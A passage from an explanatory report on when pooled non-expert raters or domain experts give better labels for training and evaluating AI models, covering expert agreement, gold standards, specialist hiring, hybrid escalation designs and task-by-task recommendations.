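Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only where a researcher felt strongly confident, which was the case in just 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. These numbers are small enough that chance could explain some of the changes, but the table still gives developers more reason to ask experts how sure they are than to expect discussion to settle their differences.

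Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of the resulting 92 labels. A stricter check, limited to pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, found 83% agreement but covered only 50 of the labels. So experts can agree fairly well once a developer has discarded the less clear cases, which are the majority.

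The recorded discussions help explain the rest. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and only an experiment could show who was right. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. More expertise wouldn't remove these disagreements, because they are about what research is for.

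The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may also share assumptions that a wider group would question.

### Who decides what counts as correct

Most of these studies compared raters and experts using a standard that came from experts. The numbers of raters and experts also varied.

| Comparison | People per item | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
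| Emotions in headlines | One expert against up to ten raters | The other experts' average |
| Hostile comments | One expert against three or six raters | Nothing; the study measured agreement |
| Restaurant reviews | One expert against three raters | Labels that two other experts agreed on |
| Summaries | Three experts against five raters | Nothing; the study compared the groups |
| Translations | Three professionals against one rater | Other professionals' error marks |
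| Emotional support | Three experts against one or more raters | The experts' median; on nine measures, also the recipients' reports |
| Science questions | Individual experts against individual outsiders | The answer from the expert who wrote the question |

Judging raters against experts makes the raters look worse if the experts share a habit that has nothing to do with being correct. If professional translators all dislike a phrase that readers find clear, raters who accept it are marked wrong. An expert standard can also hide cases where the raters were right, as the mislabelled "president" nearly did.

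The number of people matters most when a study compares judgements of single items, so the headline study favoured its raters by comparing a pool of them with one expert. In the translation study, the professionals had three times as many judgements per passage. That probably mattered less, because each translation's score was averaged over 2,000 passages, which leaves little random error.

The evidence for experts is strongest on the science questions, where an answer can be objectively wrong. The translation results are also convincing, because two separate groups of professionals reached nearly the same ranking using different methods and could identify the errors. The case for experts is weakest in the emotional support study, where the only outside evidence favoured the raters on most of the measures it covered.

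### The move to specialist raters

AI companies have been hiring more specialists. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off about 500 generalist raters and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold. Recruiting companies such as Mercor find doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and judge answers. Two of OpenAI's 2025 tests, HealthBench for medical questions and GDPval for professional work, also rely on experts' criteria or preferences.

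One likely reason is that AI systems can now do much of the work on which ordinary raters match experts. In the German study of hostile comments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, while people labelled 5,000 for $416. Classifiers trained on the full set of AI labels did better than those trained on the human labels, even though Hakimi and colleagues tested both against the majority label from human raters. In the study of emotional support, an AI model's scores matched the experts' about as closely as the experts' scores matched one another. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas did too, except on whether an idea was sound, which was where the experts agreed with one another least.

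The safety proposals were harder. In August 2026, the best model Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and the others did not do measurably better than chance. Developers still need experts for work like this, and on other tasks they need at least some experts to check whether an AI judge can be trusted.

Specialists can share errors too. If twenty oncologists all trained on the same textbook, pooling their answers offers hardly any protection against a mistake in it. Their expertise is also limited to their own subject. An oncologist has no special expertise in judging whether a joke is offensive, and is not a typical member of the public either.

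### Sending disputed items to experts

A developer can combine the two sources by asking ordinary raters first and sending an item to an expert only if the raters disagree. Suppose three raters judge each of 1,000 claims at 8 cents a judgement, and an expert who is right 95% of the time charges $2 per claim. The table below gives the results for two rater pools. In the first, raters are right 80% of the time on every claim. The second is the pool from the earlier example, where one claim in five is misleading and raters are right on only 20% of those.

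| Method | Accuracy if no claims are misleading | Accuracy if one in five is misleading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three raters | 90% | 74% | $240 |
| Expert judges everything | 95% | 95% | $2,000 |
| Expert judges only split claims | 97% | 87% | $1,200 |

With the first pool, the mixed design is cheaper and more accurate than the expert alone, because three raters who agree are almost always right. With the second pool, it is much less accurate than the expert, because the raters all agree on a wrong answer for 11% of all claims and the expert never sees those claims.

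Both pools split on 48% of claims, so the developer can't tell from the raters' answers which pool it has. It can find out by having the expert also check a random sample of 50 unanimous answers, which costs $100. The expert would dispute about three of them in the first case, mostly through the expert's own errors, and about 12 in the second. A result like the second would be a good reason to send the expert more of the unanimous claims.

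The German study comes closest to testing this idea, although its expert reviewed a sample instead of settling disputes. The 96.3% match on unanimous comments suggests that, for this task, a developer could accept unanimous answers and spend the expert's time on the rest. This may not hold in medicine or physics, where people are more likely to share a false belief.

A few expert labels can also improve pooled answers on items the experts haven't seen. Snow and colleagues used such labels to learn each rater's typical errors, then weighted the votes accordingly. For groups of two to ten raters, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points in judging whether one sentence follows from another and 3.4 points in judging the order of events.

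An expert can also correct existing labels instead of labeling from scratch. The expert whom Donhauser and colleagues used for the restaurant reviews took several hours to accept 1,333 earlier labels, revise 92 and delete 10. This saves time, but people who see an answer first may accept it too readily, and this expert had helped prepare the earlier labels.

Pooled raters can also be used to check experts. When nine out of ten raters reject an expert's label, as they did with the Egyptian president, a second expert should look at it. This adds little work, since such cases are rare when the experts are good, and it helps catch mistakes that nobody would otherwise question.

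### Choosing a source

Whether pooled raters or experts are the better source depends on what knowledge the question requires and whose opinion the developer wants. In the table, "pooled raters" means people without special training in the subject.

| Type of task | Better source | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday reading, such as the sense of a common word | Pooled raters | Ten raters matched 176 of 177 expert labels and were right about the other |
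| Clear criteria that need some interpretation, such as hostility in comments | Pooled raters, with an expert for split items | The expert matched 96.3% of unanimous answers |
| Exact marking under detailed rules | Experts, or raters trained in the rules | Models trained on the expert's labels did better on the harder review task |
| Fine differences in quality, such as between good translations | Several experts, each judging all the versions | Professionals' rankings agreed across methods; ordinary raters barely separated the versions |
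| Specialist facts that are hard to look up | Experts | 65% accuracy against 34% |
| How an answer feels to the person who receives it | The recipients themselves | Ordinary raters came closer than experts to recipients' reports on six of nine measures |
| Professional judgement without a known answer, such as the promise of a research idea | Several experts, with their confidence and disagreements on record | Safety researchers agreed 53% of the time at first, and 68% when strongly confident after discussion |
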